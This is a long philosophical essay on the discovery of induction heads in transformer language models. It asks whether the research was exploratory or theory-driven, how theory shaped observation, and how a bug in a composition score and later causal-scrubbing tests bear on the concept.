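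Elhage and colleagues don't report varying the kind of data they trained their models on. Kawata and colleagues later found that such differences can determine whether a model learns an induction head or a positional shortcut. The kind of broad survey Steinle describes might well have varied the training data, but an inquiry guided by the equations had less reason to, since the data don't appear in them.

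The authors' description of their purpose also counts against the fit. They contrast their work with earlier studies that "empirically describe attention patterns", and say that they analysed toy models "only really then to illustrate and support our theory." A defender of the exploratory account could reply that this explains only why they included the toy models, which leaves open how they first found the heads.

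Beauchemin and Staley assemble a stricter test from the literature to argue that sorting experiments this way isn't very useful. An exploratory experiment must vary the conditions, help generate new concepts or other representations, use theory only in certain limited ways, and not test a prediction from a prior theory. The random-token experiment and the eigenvalue check both fail because they test predictions. By this standard, the published analysis of induction heads is not exploratory experimentation. The standard can't be applied to the first sighting of induction heads, because nobody has described it.

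### What the exploratory account has to assume

The documents show that the researchers compared models, stated an if-then rule, found a good way to display it, and demonstrated the effect in a very simple model. They also show that observation informed the framework. Concluding that the discovery was exploratory in Steinle's sense requires assuming some history that the documents don't establish.

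The first assumption is that the comparisons began before anyone expected to find heads of this kind. This is quite likely, given how much experimental work came before the published analysis. The second is that Olah came across the behaviour while examining heads broadly, not just heads already selected by a measure of composition. The remark that certain heads were "originally looked at" because of their K-composition makes this less certain, though it probably refers only to the published example. The third is that seeing the heads helped form the idea of composition. The credit statement supports this, but only if its list of contributions can be taken at face value.

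Steinle filled similar gaps in Ampère's case with documents Ampère produced while working. He recommends laboratory records, sketches, loose notes and even access logs, because people don't write them to present their work to others. The equivalents at Anthropic would be notebooks, internal messages and saved plots from around the first half of 2021, none of which are public.

A recollection from Olah would help, but it wouldn't fully replace them. Steinle observes that scientists find it difficult to describe an earlier state of confusion once they have the concepts that cleared it up. The remark about K-composition illustrates this difficulty, since the group probably chose that name only after the discovery.

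## Can research be exploratory when a theory is already in place?

The Anthropic group knew far more about transformers than Ampère knew about currents. It had the architecture's equations, a research programme carried over from vision models, and perhaps an early idea of composition. Several philosophers have argued that exploration doesn't require a blank slate, and many of their examples come from biology, where researchers often explore systems they already know a lot about. If exploration did require something close to a blank slate, the group wasn't exploring, and the account in which theory and observation developed together would mix two incompatible kinds of work.

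### One gene or all of them

The philosopher Laura Franklin (2005), in *Exploratory Experiments*, compared two studies of yeast. A yeast cell needs more histones, the proteins its DNA winds around, when it prepares to divide. In the early 1980s, Lynna Hereford and her collaborators wanted to know how the cell controls this. The cell might vary its supply of histone messenger RNA (mRNA), the working copy of a gene from which it builds a protein, or it might keep that supply stable and vary how fast it turns mRNA into protein. The team sampled a culture every few minutes and measured histone mRNA with a Northern blot, which measures one kind of mRNA at a time. The amount changed dramatically over the cell cycle, which suggested that the cell controls histone production by varying its mRNA supply.

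In 1998, Paul Spellman and colleagues sampled yeast in much the same way, but with DNA microarrays, glass slides that measure nearly all of a cell's mRNA at once. They collected about 400,000 measurements, searched them for regular cycles using Fourier analysis, and found about 800 genes whose mRNA varied. Researchers using the older technique had found about 100 in two decades.

Both teams relied on what Franklin calls a theoretical background, which included knowledge of how genes work and of the phases of cell division. Hereford also had a local theory about the particular things she was measuring. She chose histones because she had good evidence that their levels varied over the cycle. Spellman's team had no reason to prefer one gene to another. Franklin counts their experiment as exploratory because it lacked a local theory, and she compares it to filling in a gap on a globe. She considers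 this very different from Steinle's cases, in which researchers also lacked a conceptual scheme.

Her distinction changes the significance of the remark that the authors "originally looked at" certain heads because of their high K-composition. Suppose the remark describes the first sighting, and Olah calculated an early composition score for many pairs of heads and examined the highest-scoring pairs. The score would have served the same purpose as Spellman's Fourier analysis. Calculating it requires a good deal of theory, but the calculation treats every pair alike and involves no claim about what any pair does. By Franklin's standard, that search is exploratory. So the best evidence for a theory-led discovery is weaker than it looks, because a theory can help to select heads without predicting their behaviour.

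Franklin also explains that the value of exploration depends on how many measurements an instrument can take at once. If it takes one at a time, an experiment without a hypothesis is usually about as promising as blowing a trumpet in the tulips every morning, which the physicist George Darwin reportedly gave as an example of a crazy experiment worth trying now and then. A local theory then saves a lot of time by suggesting where to look. If the instrument takes thousands of measurements at once, almost any intervention will show something.

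A trained transformer is an extreme case. When a two-layer model with 12 heads per layer reads 2,048 tokens, it computes about 50 million attention weights, more than a hundred times as many numbers as Spellman's team collected. Researchers can easily save all of these weights exactly, but they don't have time to look at them all. This made exploration a sensible strategy for the group, though it doesn't prove that the group adopted it.

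### What the vision research led them to expect

Part of the group's theoretical background came from *Zoom In*, an essay on vision models by Olah and colleagues (2020). They made three claims, which they called speculative: neural networks contain meaningful features, such as neurons that respond to curves or to dogs' heads in any pose; weights connect these features into circuits that people can study and understand; and similar features and circuits form in different networks. They also drew on the history of microscopes and the discovery of cells, as Dynamically Typed notes in *Distill*, a short review of the essay.

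The comparison suits an exploratory project because people could see cells under a microscope without having predicted them, though they had to think that very small things were worth looking at. *Zoom In* argued that single neurons and even single weights in neural networks similarly deserve serious investigation. Olah's group also presented its vision research as exploratory and at an early stage.

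This background gave the group reason to expect circuits of some kind, but not induction heads in particular. The vision models had no attention heads, and nothing about a curve detector suggests a mechanism that looks for an earlier copy of the current token. Someone who accepted all three claims could just as easily have expected heads that match brackets or track the subject of a sentence. Even the general expectation was uncertain, since research of this kind had until then mostly been about vision, as Olsson and colleagues point out.

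The claim about similar circuits is more useful, because it may have predicted later induction heads, though not the first. In the interview *Chris Olah on what the hell is going on inside neural networks*, Olah compares networks to animals with similar anatomies and says that the same features and circuits form even when researchers change the training data or the architecture. Nobody could have used this idea to work out what the first induction head would do. But once somebody had found one, the idea was a good reason to expect more in other models, and the group and Nanda did later find them there.

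### Known equations, unknown contents

The rest of the background was mathematics, which is harder to classify. In *Rethinking the Role of Theory in Exploratory Experimentation*, Colaço states Franklin's distinction more precisely. A background theory applies to a system because the system belongs to a certain class, as a theory of how neurons signal applies to any brain region. A local theory describes the components of one particular system and how they affect one another.

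The path expansion is a background theory as long as its matrices are only symbols, because it holds for every model with the same architecture. But anyone with access to a trained model can substitute its weights into the equation, which then describes that model's components and all their interactions with no error beyond rounding. Biologists have no comparable description of a yeast cell. By Colaço's definition, the group seems to have had a complete local theory of each model as soon as training ended, even though they didn't yet know what most of the heads did.

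One could defend the distinction by arguing that a list of weights isn't a theory, because it gives nobody a reason to examine one head before another. Hereford's theory led her to histones, but 2.5 billion numbers in a matrix don't direct a researcher to anything until she knows what to look for. Elhage and colleagues describe their framework as a "new but mathematically equivalent way" of thinking about transformers. Because it is equivalent, it adds no facts to the published equations. It gives researchers different quantities to calculate and plot, which makes it more like an instrument than a hypothesis. On this view, the group had no local theory of induction heads until somebody could describe what one did.

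Colaço disagrees with where Franklin drew the line. He thinks researchers can use a local theory to direct an exploratory experiment as long as they aren't trying to test it. His examples come from transcranial magnetic stimulation, in which a magnetic pulse induces electrical activity in the brain. In 1999, Menkes and colleagues hypothesised that depression involves an underactive left frontal lobe, and that inhibiting the right lobe would restore the balance and relieve the symptoms. They tested this on patients and controls. Levkovitz and colleagues (2009) also stimulated the brains of depressed patients, but they tried four combinations of coil and intensity to see which factors might matter. They targeted the prefrontal cortex because of what researchers already believed about depression, but they weren't testing that belief.

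Olah's Stanford seminar fits this description closely. He chose a head to examine after showing that the second-layer heads mattered most and that this one copied tokens. Franklin would probably have to treat these claims about one model's components as local theory. Colaço could still call the next step exploratory, because Olah looked at the attention patterns without announcing what he expected to see. But the seminar may not follow the order of the discovery, so it shows only that the research could have happened this way.

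### Single experiments and whole programmes

Richard Burian introduced the term "exploratory experimentation" in 1997, independently of Steinle. His example was Jean Brachet, a biologist who spent years finding out where and when nucleic acids occur in cells. Brachet looked for correlations between their presence and changes in the developing organism. According to Beauchemin and Staley, Burian stresses cross-checking. Any one technique might produce an artefact, so Brachet's group combined new techniques with older ones until they were reasonably sure they were following the same substance. They could then identify it by where and when it appeared, whatever they thought its function was.

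This describes the later research on induction heads better than the first sighting. After somebody had noticed the heads, researchers developed ways to identify them by their attention on random tokens, the eigenvalues of their circuits, or the effect of removing them. Olsson and colleagues also later defined the heads by behaviour, so people who disagree about the mechanism can still agree about which heads they mean.

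Kenneth Waters's account fits the whole history better. In *The Nature and Context of Exploratory Experimentation* (2007), he suggests that exploratory experiments are typically informed by theory even when they aren't driven by it, and that some of the differences between exploratory and theory-driven work are matters of degree. He also separates experiments from research programmes. A largely exploratory programme can include experiments that test predictions, so the random-token test and the eigenvalue check don't show that their programme was theory-driven.

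Elliott describes Waters's earlier study of classical genetics, which argued that geneticists between the 1920s and the 1940s used the theory of how parents transmit genes as a tool and spent little of their effort testing it. By tracing a mutant trait to a gene on a particular chromosome, they could learn about the biological process that the mutation had disturbed. The Anthropic group used the path expansion in much the same way, to find out what the heads were doing rather than to test the expansion itself.

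This makes the third account of the discovery quite plausible, since exploration and theory can alternate within one programme. But almost any successful project involves some exchange between theory and observation, so the account is informative only if it identifies particular exchanges. The credit statement links Elhage's evidence about neurons to one idea in the framework, the residual stream as a communication channel, but it doesn't identify the idea that the induction heads inspired.

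### Where the classifications disagree

Elliott classifies exploratory experiments by their aim, the role theory plays in them, and how researchers vary the conditions. His example is nanotoxicology, the study of whether very small particles are harmful. Toxicologists normally expect harm to rise with the mass of a substance, but a smaller mass of nanoparticles can do as much harm as a larger one, or more, if its total surface area is greater. Researchers explore where the rule about mass fails, so the theory serves as a starting point or foil.

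The induction-head research fits two of Elliott's aims, "identifying regularities" and "developing techniques", the second because so much effort went into viewers and scores. If Olah began with the bump in the training curve, the aim might have been to resolve an anomaly, though the bump may have been surprising without contradicting any accepted theory. The equations provided background information. The methods from the vision research were a starting point that the group had to revise, much as toxicologists had to revise the rule about mass. For variation, the group could take huge numbers of measurements at once, and it later used several techniques on the same heads.

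Elliott allows research to hold more than one position on each dimension, and his scheme is better for describing research than for ruling anything out. He does exclude experiments designed to test a specific prediction, such as Arthur Eddington's observations of starlight during an eclipse, and the smeared-key experiment belongs with these. The different ways somebody might first have noticed an induction head are harder to classify. Here is how four sets of criteria apply to them.

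| Possible step | Steinle | Franklin | Elliott | Colaço |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Browsing through heads without selecting any | Exploratory if it led to new concepts | Exploratory | Exploratory | Exploratory |
| Examining the pairs with the highest composition scores | Doubtful | Exploratory | Exploratory | Exploratory |
| Examining one head because it copies | Doubtful | Doubtful | Doubtful without more variation | Exploratory |
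| Testing the rule on random tokens, or smearing the keys | Not exploratory | Not exploratory | Not exploratory | Not exploratory |

The disagreements are all about searches that used some theory to narrow the field, and the surviving evidence suggests that induction heads were found by such a search. Others have noticed that the usual categories fit these cases badly. *Experiments, Simulations, and Lessons from Experimental Evolution*, a dissertation on laboratory studies of natural selection, describes a "poorly characterized middle ground" between testing hypotheses and exploring. In *Toward a More Accurate Notion of Exploratory Research (And Why it Matters)*, Feest and Devezer (2025) argue that the split between exploratory and confirmatory research includes counterintuitive assumptions about what exploration is. Philosophers don't seem to have published a classification of the induction-head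 research.

### What does exploration add?

The more theory philosophers allow into exploration, the less clear it is why the category matters. Jutta Schickore made a stronger version of this complaint in 2016, which Beauchemin and Staley discuss at length. She argued that Steinle and Burian were describing two different things, and that neither had shown how exploration produces knowledge in a distinctive way. A follower of Popper can accept every detail of Steinle's history and still say that Ampère's three weeks only gave him ideas, which became knowledge when somebody tested them. Replying that exploration produces skills instead of claims doesn't help, because Steinle says its lasting results are concepts and classifications, and Schickore thinks that knowledge of those consists of claims too.

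If she is right, how induction heads were discovered has little to do with how anyone knows about them. The justification would come entirely from the random-token test and the later experiments, and Olah's first look at a head would be only an anecdote.

Beauchemin and Staley reply that an inquiry is exploratory because of its aims, not because it uses a separate kind of experiment. They think these aims determine which mistakes researchers take most care to avoid. Their example is the search for new particles at the Large Hadron Collider. Some searches look for an effect that one theory predicts. Others look for any excess over what the accepted theory, the Standard Model, predicts for a certain class of collisions. Physicists use the same detector, the same kinds of simulation and the same statistics for both.

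Physicists choose which collisions to count differently in the two kinds of search. In a search for one theory's effect, they choose the criteria most sensitive to that effect, so that finding nothing rules out as much of the theory as possible. In a broad search, they rely more on what the detector measures well. Finding nothing then usually rules out less of any one theory, but they have a better chance of catching something nobody predicted. In both, they weigh the risk of a false discovery against the risk of missing a real one, but they strike a different balance.

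Karaca, in *A case study in experimental exploration*, had used the same collider to argue that exploration can depend on theories of the phenomena under study. He identified exploration with procedures that extend the range of possible outcomes. Beauchemin and Staley agree with him about the role of theory but think his criterion is too broad, because raising the beam's energy would also count as exploration.

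Interpretability researchers face a similar choice when they search for attention heads. The prefix-matching test on random tokens finds only heads that follow the induction rule. A composition score identifies any pair of heads that interact strongly, but researchers then have to work out what the pair does. Researchers who looked only for virtual attention heads could easily have missed the induction heads. They couldn't have run the prefix-matching test first, because nobody yet knew the rule it tests for.

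A broad search can justify claims directly, though Schickore's imagined follower of Popper would still call it a way of getting ideas. Elhage and colleagues could claim that their model had no other significant composition because they had measured all the pairs. Testing a single hypothesis would not have been enough. The claim was only as reliable as the search behind it, as the later correction to their diagram showed.

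*Exploratory Analysis and the Expected Value of Experimentation* offers a more modest answer, that exploring data helps researchers judge how much they can expect to gain from further experiments. Olah's test for copying did this in the seminar. It took one calculation per head and narrowed down which heads were worth reading closely.

Under Beauchemin and Staley's approach, the answer depends on what Olah wanted when he first looked at an induction head. That is awkward for the history, because the published papers record what the group later set out to demonstrate, which may be different. Olah was exploring if he would have counted any behaviour he could understand as a success, even if a composition score had led him to the head. But if he was checking whether a second-layer head used shifted keys to find repeated text, he was testing a prediction, even if he did it by browsing.

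## Did the framework shape what the researchers saw?

When Olah first looked at an induction head, he was looking at a plot that somebody had designed, of a model that somebody had chosen to train. Theory can influence such choices even when nobody is testing it. Philosophers call this influence of theory on observation theory-ladenness, and it could be a problem for both of the simpler accounts of the discovery. If the framework determined what the researchers could see, they didn't find the heads just by looking. If the framework's measurements favoured induction heads from the start, the explanation was easier to confirm than it should have been.

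### How theory gets into an observation

In 1958 the philosopher Norwood Russell Hanson argued that seeing is theory-laden. He imagined Tycho Brahe and Johannes Kepler watching the same dawn. Tycho, who believed the Sun goes round the Earth, sees the Sun climb above a fixed horizon, while Kepler sees the horizon turn away from a stationary Sun.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Theory and Observation in Science* (2009) describes an experiment that Thomas Kuhn used to make a similar point. Psychologists briefly showed people trick playing cards, such as a black four of hearts, and they reported seeing ordinary ones. They noticed something wrong only after seeing the cards repeatedly. Kuhn concluded that scientists with different concepts may have different visual experiences when they look at the same thing.

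Theory also affects what people record. Kuhn pointed out that a follower of Aristotle watching a pendulum would measure the stone's weight, its starting height and how long it took to come to rest, while Galileo would measure the radius, the angle and the time per swing.

Instruments depend on theory as well. Anyone who uses a thermometer relies on claims about how it responds to heat. If those claims are false, the reading is unreliable, even if the user has never thought about them.

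People can describe the same observation in ways that assume more or less theory. A doctor might report red spots, symptoms of measles, or a patient with measles. Someone watching an attention head might report that it attends from "D" to "urs", that it continues a repeated name, or that it gets its keys from a previous-token head. Only the last description needs the idea of K-composition.

### What an attention plot assumes

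A person who knows about induction heads may see a diagonal stripe as a head continuing a repeated passage. Someone else may see only a line, and might miss it if it is faint. But expecting a stripe can't put one in the plot, because a program draws the plot from numbers that anyone can check. In *Theory Ladenness*, Votsis, Tacca and Schurz report a similar reply from the psychologist William Brewer, who accepts that beliefs affect perception but thinks the stimulus can affect it just as strongly and often overrides them.

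Expectations can influence observations more when researchers decide which details matter. In 1875 the physicist Arthur Worthington began studying the splashes that drops make on a hard surface. He watched them by flashes of light and drew them as symmetrical. When he switched to photography in 1894, he saw that the splashes were irregular. He went back to his old drawings and found that he had recorded some lopsided splashes but dismissed them as accidents.

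Saved attention weights are like Worthington's photographs, but the names researchers give to heads can be more like his drawings. The previous-token head in the model that Elhage and colleagues analysed attends mainly to the previous token and, to a lesser extent, to the current token and the one two back. They say so in the paper, but the name describes only the attention that the explanation by shifted keys requires.

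The plots show attention weighted by the length of the value vector, which assumes that a head does little when it moves a short vector. That is usually sensible, although a short vector could matter a lot if later computations were very sensitive to its direction. Elhage and colleagues also published the unweighted attention of one induction head on parts of the Harry Potter passage. It shows the same behaviour, so the weighting didn't create it.

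The researchers chose colours based on the composition they had measured, which is a clearer case of theory directing attention. They admitted that this made the other heads harder to investigate, and they linked to a separate interface for more general exploration.

Ian Hacking gave the best-known reply to Hanson and Kuhn in *Representing and Intervening* (1983). He accepted that observations often depend on some theory, but denied that they must depend on the theory in dispute. A biologist's microscope depends on optics, which contains no claims about cells. One of his examples was small dense bodies in blood platelets. They appeared in the same arrangement under electron and fluorescence microscopes, which work by unrelated physical processes. It would be a remarkable coincidence if both had produced the same illusion.

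Drawing an attention plot requires the published equations for attention, but not the path expansion or any view about composition. Someone who rejected everything Elhage and colleagues wrote about composition would draw the same stripe. Similarly, the chemists Joseph Priestley and Antoine Lavoisier interpreted the same experiment differently. They ran a gas into a tube over water, added another gas and recorded how much the water level changed. Priestley thought the change measured phlogiston, a substance that burning was supposed to release, while Lavoisier came to think it measured oxygen. They still reported the same levels, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy.

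Hacking's argument from coincidence applies less neatly. The random-token plots come from running the model, while the eigenvalue test uses only its weights, and their results agree on the induction heads. But the model computes its attention from those same weights, so the two methods are less independent than his two microscopes.

### Choosing models that suited the theory

Hacking's reply also doesn't cover the choice of which models to study. Elhage and colleagues studied attention-only models, where no mechanism that needs an MLP layer could appear. MLP layers contain two-thirds of the parameters in a standard transformer, and the researchers acknowledged that their approach might explain less than the remaining third, since many attention heads interact with MLPs.

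The way their models handled position ruled out the version of induction that uses Q-composition, which needs a head to carry a position from one token to another. *Induction heads*, an illustrated explainer, shows that heads in these models can use position to decide where to attend, but the values they move don't contain it.

Elhage and colleagues point out that their scheme rules out this kind of algorithm without distorting the QK matrices the way the popular rotary scheme does. So a choice that kept the matrices readable also removed the main rival to K-composition. But according to *Induction heads*, transformers seem able to recover positions, so they could in theory still use the rival algorithm, though there was no evidence that any had.

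The group's choice of models therefore helped determine that it would first see induction performed through K-composition. That choice didn't determine whether the models would perform induction at all, and Nanda noted on AXRP that the group went on to find the circuit in every transformer it looked at. Looking at other models could correct for the influence of the first choice. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy draws the same lesson from Kuhn's pendulum example, that the influence of theory on what people notice is "neither inevitable nor irremediable."

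### Weak and strong dependence

Karaca (2013), in *The Strong and Weak Senses of Theory-Ladenness of Experimentation*, argues that philosophers have used "theory-ladenness" for very different relations between theory and experiment. His example is a series of experiments at the Stanford Linear Accelerator Center between 1967 and 1973, in which physicists fired electrons at protons. The results helped show that protons are made of smaller particles, now called quarks. The physicists relied on quantum field theory and Maxwell's theory of electromagnetism. But as Karaca explains in his later work on the Large Hadron Collider, they had no established theory of what was inside a proton, and learned about it by systematically varying the experimental conditions.

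That is theory-ladenness in the weak sense, a commitment to background theories. The strong sense corresponds to what Karaca, in *A Case Study in the Philosophy of Scientific Experimentation*, calls theory-driven experiment. Researchers design, carry out and interpret such an experiment within a prevailing theory, to answer specific questions that already arise from the theory. An experiment can be theory-laden in the weak sense without being theory-driven.

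An attention plot is theory-laden only in the weak sense, since it relies on the equations that define the model. The choice of attention-only models is somewhere in between. The mathematics helped motivate it, but so did the group's lack of progress with MLPs.

The composition score is closer to the strong sense than it might appear. Although it doesn't test a prediction and is calculated the same way for every pair of heads, it measures how strongly one head reads what another wrote. That question came from the circuits framework, and nobody could have thought of the score without some idea of composition. Whether the score favours a particular answer depends on the version. The one that Elhage and colleagues intended to use doesn't favour induction heads, but the one that their code computed does.

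### The error in the composition diagram

For K-composition, the intended score is

$$\frac{\lVert W_{QK}^{(2)}\,W_{OV}^{(1)}\rVert}{\lVert W_{QK}^{(2)}\rVert\;\lVert W_{OV}^{(1)}\rVert}$$

where (1) marks the earlier head and (2) the later one. The double bars stand for the Frobenius norm, a measure of a matrix's size that is the square root of the sum of its squared entries. If the later head's keys ignore everything the earlier head writes, the score is 0. Unrelated matrices still overlap a little by chance (about $1/\sqrt{768}$, or 0.036, in a model with 768 dimensions), so the researchers subtracted the amount they would expect from random matrices of the same shape.

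Each of the two matrices is a product, so the numerator is the size of $W_Q^T W_K W_O W_V$. The first two factors belong to the later head and the last two to the earlier one. This product has 768 rows and columns, but each head works in only 64 dimensions. The group had written a software library to speed up calculations like this.

One of the library's shortcuts was to move a matrix from one end of a product to the other. This preserves non-zero eigenvalues, because if $ABx = \lambda x$ and $\lambda$ isn't zero, then $BA(Bx) = \lambda(Bx)$. Researchers can therefore find the non-zero eigenvalues from whichever of $AB$ and $BA$ is smaller. The shortcut can change the norm, but the library used it for norms too, computing the norm of $W_K W_O W_V W_Q^T$ or of another rearrangement in the same cyclic order.

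A simplified case that isn't in the published correction makes the consequence easier to see. Suppose each head has only one dimension instead of 64, so that each of the four matrices reduces to a single direction in the residual stream:

- $v$ is the direction the earlier head reads from.
- $o$ is the direction it writes to.
- $k$ is the direction from which the later head computes its keys.
- $q$ is the direction from which the later head computes its queries.

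The intended product is then $q\,(k\cdot o)\,v^T$, whose size is $|k\cdot o|\,|q|\,|v|$. Moving $q$ to the other end gives the single number $(k\cdot o)(v\cdot q)$, whose size is $|k\cdot o|\,|v\cdot q|$. If all four directions have length 1, dividing by the sizes of the two heads' own matrices changes nothing, and the scores are:

| Pair of heads | $k\cdot o$ | $v\cdot q$ | Intended score | Computed score |
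|---|---|---|---|---|
| Previous-token head and induction head | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Pair that composes for a partly similar purpose | 1 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Pair that composes for a different purpose | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Pair that doesn't compose | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

The extra factor $v\cdot q$ measures whether the later head's query reads the same kind of information that the earlier head moved. In an induction head, $v$ and $q$ must point the same way, because the previous-token head's mark and the induction head's query both concern a token's identity.

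Other useful pairs wouldn't satisfy this condition. For example, a head might attend from verbs to any word preceded by "the". Its keys would depend entirely on what an earlier head wrote, so the intended score would be high. But the earlier head moves the information that a token was "the", while the query depends on the current token being a verb. If the directions representing these two facts are at right angles, the computed score is 0.

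The faulty score therefore gave high values to induction heads and hid other kinds of composition. Olah explains in his correction to the paper that the score measured how much the induction head's query is built from the subspace that the previous-token head moved information into. He is right that the code had "implicitly computed something quite interesting", because the group had accidentally written a fairly good detector for induction heads.

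Olah suggests that whoever wrote the code mistakenly applied a rule about eigenvalues to singular values, which determine the norm. The mistake therefore doesn't seem to have come from an expectation about induction heads. The diagram was theory-laden in the way the thermometer is. It relied on a mathematical claim that the researchers didn't know they were making, and the claim was false.

Expectations may still have helped the mistake survive. The original diagram showed one first-layer head composing with a few second-layer heads, and almost no other composition. This result was clean and easy to interpret, and people are less likely to suspect their code when its output makes sense.

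A case from physics suggests how the group could have caught it. In the 1920s, Hans Pettersson's assistants in Vienna reported flashes on a screen that Ernest Rutherford's group in Cambridge didn't see. James Chadwick visited and, without telling them, alternated normal runs with runs in which no particles could reach the screen. The assistants reported flashes at almost the same rate in both.

The philosopher Alisa Bokulich recommends a milder version of the same idea, in which researchers test their methods on synthetic data with known properties. A pair of invented heads from the third row of the table would have exposed the error, because the right answer is 1 and the code would have returned 0. The researchers' baseline of random matrices was less suited to exposing it, because if they used the same library to compute the baseline, that was wrong too.

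### What the correction changed

Olah reports that the bug affected only one diagram. In the corrected diagram, K-composition with the previous-token head is as important as before, but there is some other composition, mainly because two of the induction heads also rely on a first-layer head that attends to the last several tokens.

The existence of the induction heads and their reliance on the previous-token head therefore don't depend on the error. But the error invalidates Elhage and colleagues' claim that the model contained significant composition with only one first-layer head. Olah doesn't say what types of composition were missed, so their speculation about why only induction heads outcompeted skip-trigram heads may still hold. However, it partly explained an absence of other composition that the software had exaggerated.

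Votsis argues in *Theory ladenness* that observation reports must represent the world truthfully as well as stand in the right logical relation to a theory. Otherwise nobody could justifiably say that one theory has more support than another. The original diagram fails the truthfulness requirement as a report about composition in general. It was much closer to the truth as a report about which pairs of heads look like parts of an induction circuit, but the paper didn't describe it that way.

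Olah reasonably considers the extra composition consistent with the original paper. Before anyone found the bug, the paper had reported heads in other two-layer models that attend a bit further back, presumably so that some induction heads can match more than one token.

If that also happens here, it may explain why the faulty score missed it. Suppose a head at the end of "old man" attends to an earlier "old man" but not to "young man". Its query must encode that "old" came before "man", which a first-layer head wrote at the current position. So part of the query is computed from an earlier head's output, while that earlier head read a token. For that part of the match, $v\cdot q$ could be close to 0 even though the two heads work together to perform induction. Olah doesn't discuss this possibility, and the published diagram isn't enough to settle it.

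The error also affected how readers saw the attention patterns. Elhage and colleagues used the composition diagram's colours in their interactive plots, so the plots presumably didn't highlight the extra first-layer head. Readers could still have found it in the uncoloured interface, but they would have had no particular reason to look.

Physicists who study gravitational waves routinely check for this kind of problem. They use models based on general relativity to extract the signal of two colliding black holes from noisy data, and they also want to test those models with the signal. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the philosopher Jamee Elder describes how they subtract the modelled signal and check whether the remainder looks like noise. If it doesn't, the signal may contain something the model leaves out. The equivalent here would be to subtract the previous-token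 term from an induction head's attention scores and look for structure in the remainder. Two of the heads would probably have had structure left over.

### Was the eigenvalue test circular?

The error also bears on a worry that Elhage and colleagues raised themselves. They had chosen heads for their high K-composition and then tested them partly on their K-composition term. If high K-composition guaranteed positive eigenvalues, the test would have been worthless. They replied that they had no reason to expect such a guarantee.

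Using a theory to produce evidence for it is harmless as long as the evidence could have gone against it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes the philosopher James Woodward on Robert Millikan, who measured the charge of the electron using oil drops. Millikan designed his experiment assuming that charge comes in fixed units, but his results could still have shown that it doesn't.

Elhage and colleagues wrote their reply before they knew about the bug, though, and the bug makes their worry more serious. In the simplified case with one dimension per head, the intended product has only one non-zero eigenvalue, $(k\cdot o)(v\cdot q)$, and the faulty score is its absolute value. So if the researchers chose heads by the faulty score, they chose them for having large eigenvalues and then tested them on their eigenvalues.

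The test was still not circular, for a reason Elhage and colleagues don't give. Reversing the sign of the later head's key matrix, $W_K$, in any pair of heads changes the sign of every entry in the product. The intended and faulty scores both stay the same, because the norm depends only on the squares of the entries, but every eigenvalue changes sign. A head that strongly prefers tokens preceded by a copy of the current one therefore becomes a head that strongly avoids them, with no change in either score.

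Real heads have 64 dimensions, which gives the test more ways to fail. These three matrices are all the same size, $\sqrt{2}$:

$$\begin{pmatrix}1&0\\0&1\end{pmatrix} \qquad \begin{pmatrix}-1&0\\0&-1\end{pmatrix} \qquad \begin{pmatrix}1&0\\0&-1\end{pmatrix}$$

The left matrix has two positive eigenvalues, the middle one has two negative eigenvalues, and the right one has one of each. A high score is compatible with all of them. (The eigenvalue test also includes the embedding matrices, which the composition score leaves out, but reversing $W_K$ has the same effect whether they are included or not.)

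In trained models, perhaps almost every pair of heads with high K-composition has positive eigenvalues. Choosing pairs by their K-composition score would then, in practice, also choose the sign. But this would result from what models learn rather than from the score's definition, and it's the kind of fact the test was supposed to discover.

This objection is even weaker against the OV half of the test. The K-composition score uses the later head's query and key matrices but not its value or output matrices, so nobody could tell from the score whether an induction head copies.

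The error weakens the reply somewhat. A high score on the intended measure doesn't show what kind of information the later head compares. But a high faulty score means that the later head's query shares some directions with the information moved by the earlier head, which is part of what matching identical tokens requires. So the faulty score could have built in a comparison between similar kinds of information, though not a preference for tokens that match.

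The bug didn't affect the eigenvalue test, because the shortcut is valid for eigenvalues. The corrected diagram also deals with the problem of how the composition score selected heads, since K-composition with the previous-token head remains just as important. But the researchers already knew how these heads behaved, which made positive eigenvalues likely even with the software fixed.

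## Has the concept survived later tests by other methods?

Elhage and colleagues tested induction heads with tools based on their own theory, on models they had chosen to suit it. If the heads were an artefact of that theory, researchers using other tools on other models should have failed to find them, or found something that worked quite differently. Several groups have since run such tests, and their results support the existence of the heads more strongly than the original explanation of them.

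### Redwood's test of the strict explanation

An explanation of a neural network's behaviour implies that some activations don't matter for that behaviour. Redwood Research's *Causal Scrubbing* tests the explanation by replacing those activations with ones from unrelated text and checking whether the behaviour persists. If it doesn't, the explanation is incomplete.

In *causal scrubbing results on induction heads*, Redwood, an AI safety organisation, studied a two-layer attention-only model with eight heads per layer. The researchers identified two induction heads and a previous-token head from their attention patterns. They then measured the model's loss after tokens for which repeating what followed the token last time tends to predict better than bigram statistics. The loss was 0.160 when the induction heads read the real text and 0.213 when they read unrelated text, so the two heads reduce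 the loss by 0.053.

In the strict explanation, the keys come only from the previous-token head, and the queries and values come only from the tokens themselves. To test this, the researchers fed the real text through those routes and unrelated text through all the others. This recovered 35% of the heads' contribution, so the loss fell only to about 0.194. They then loosened the explanation in steps.

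| Explanation | Query | Key | Value | All together |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strict | 51% | 79% | 90% | 35% |
| 1. All first-layer heads contribute, through their average attention | 76% | 86% | 97% | 62% |
| 2. As 1, but queries and keys draw on the last three tokens | 87% | 91% | 97% | 76% |
| 3. As 2, but the previous-token head and the heads that attend to copies of the current token run freely | 98% | 97% | 97% | 91% |
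| 4. As 2, but for queries, those copy-attending heads act as if they attended only to the current token | 97% | 91% | 97% | 86% |
| 5. As 4, with some exceptions for the previous-token head | 97% | 94% | 97% | 89% |

The errors compound, so the strict explanation's combined score is close to the product of its three separate scores (0.51 × 0.79 × 0.90 ≈ 0.36), and the query lowers it the most. But the query's low score doesn't show that the heads match something other than the current token. Many first-layer heads attend partly to their own position, which changes the token's representation in a predictable way, and the induction heads learn to use the changed version. In the strict test, that change came from an unrelated text, which probably mixed traces of the wrong token into the query. Explanation 1 corrects this while still matching a single token, and it raises the score from 35%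 to 62%. Extending the match to three tokens adds another 14 points.

Explanation 3 scores highest but is the least specific, because it leaves several heads' normal behaviour unchanged. Explanation 5 is more specific and allows for quirks such as the previous-token head's behaviour on "I've", where the curly apostrophe is two tokens and the head skips both and attends from "ve" to "I".

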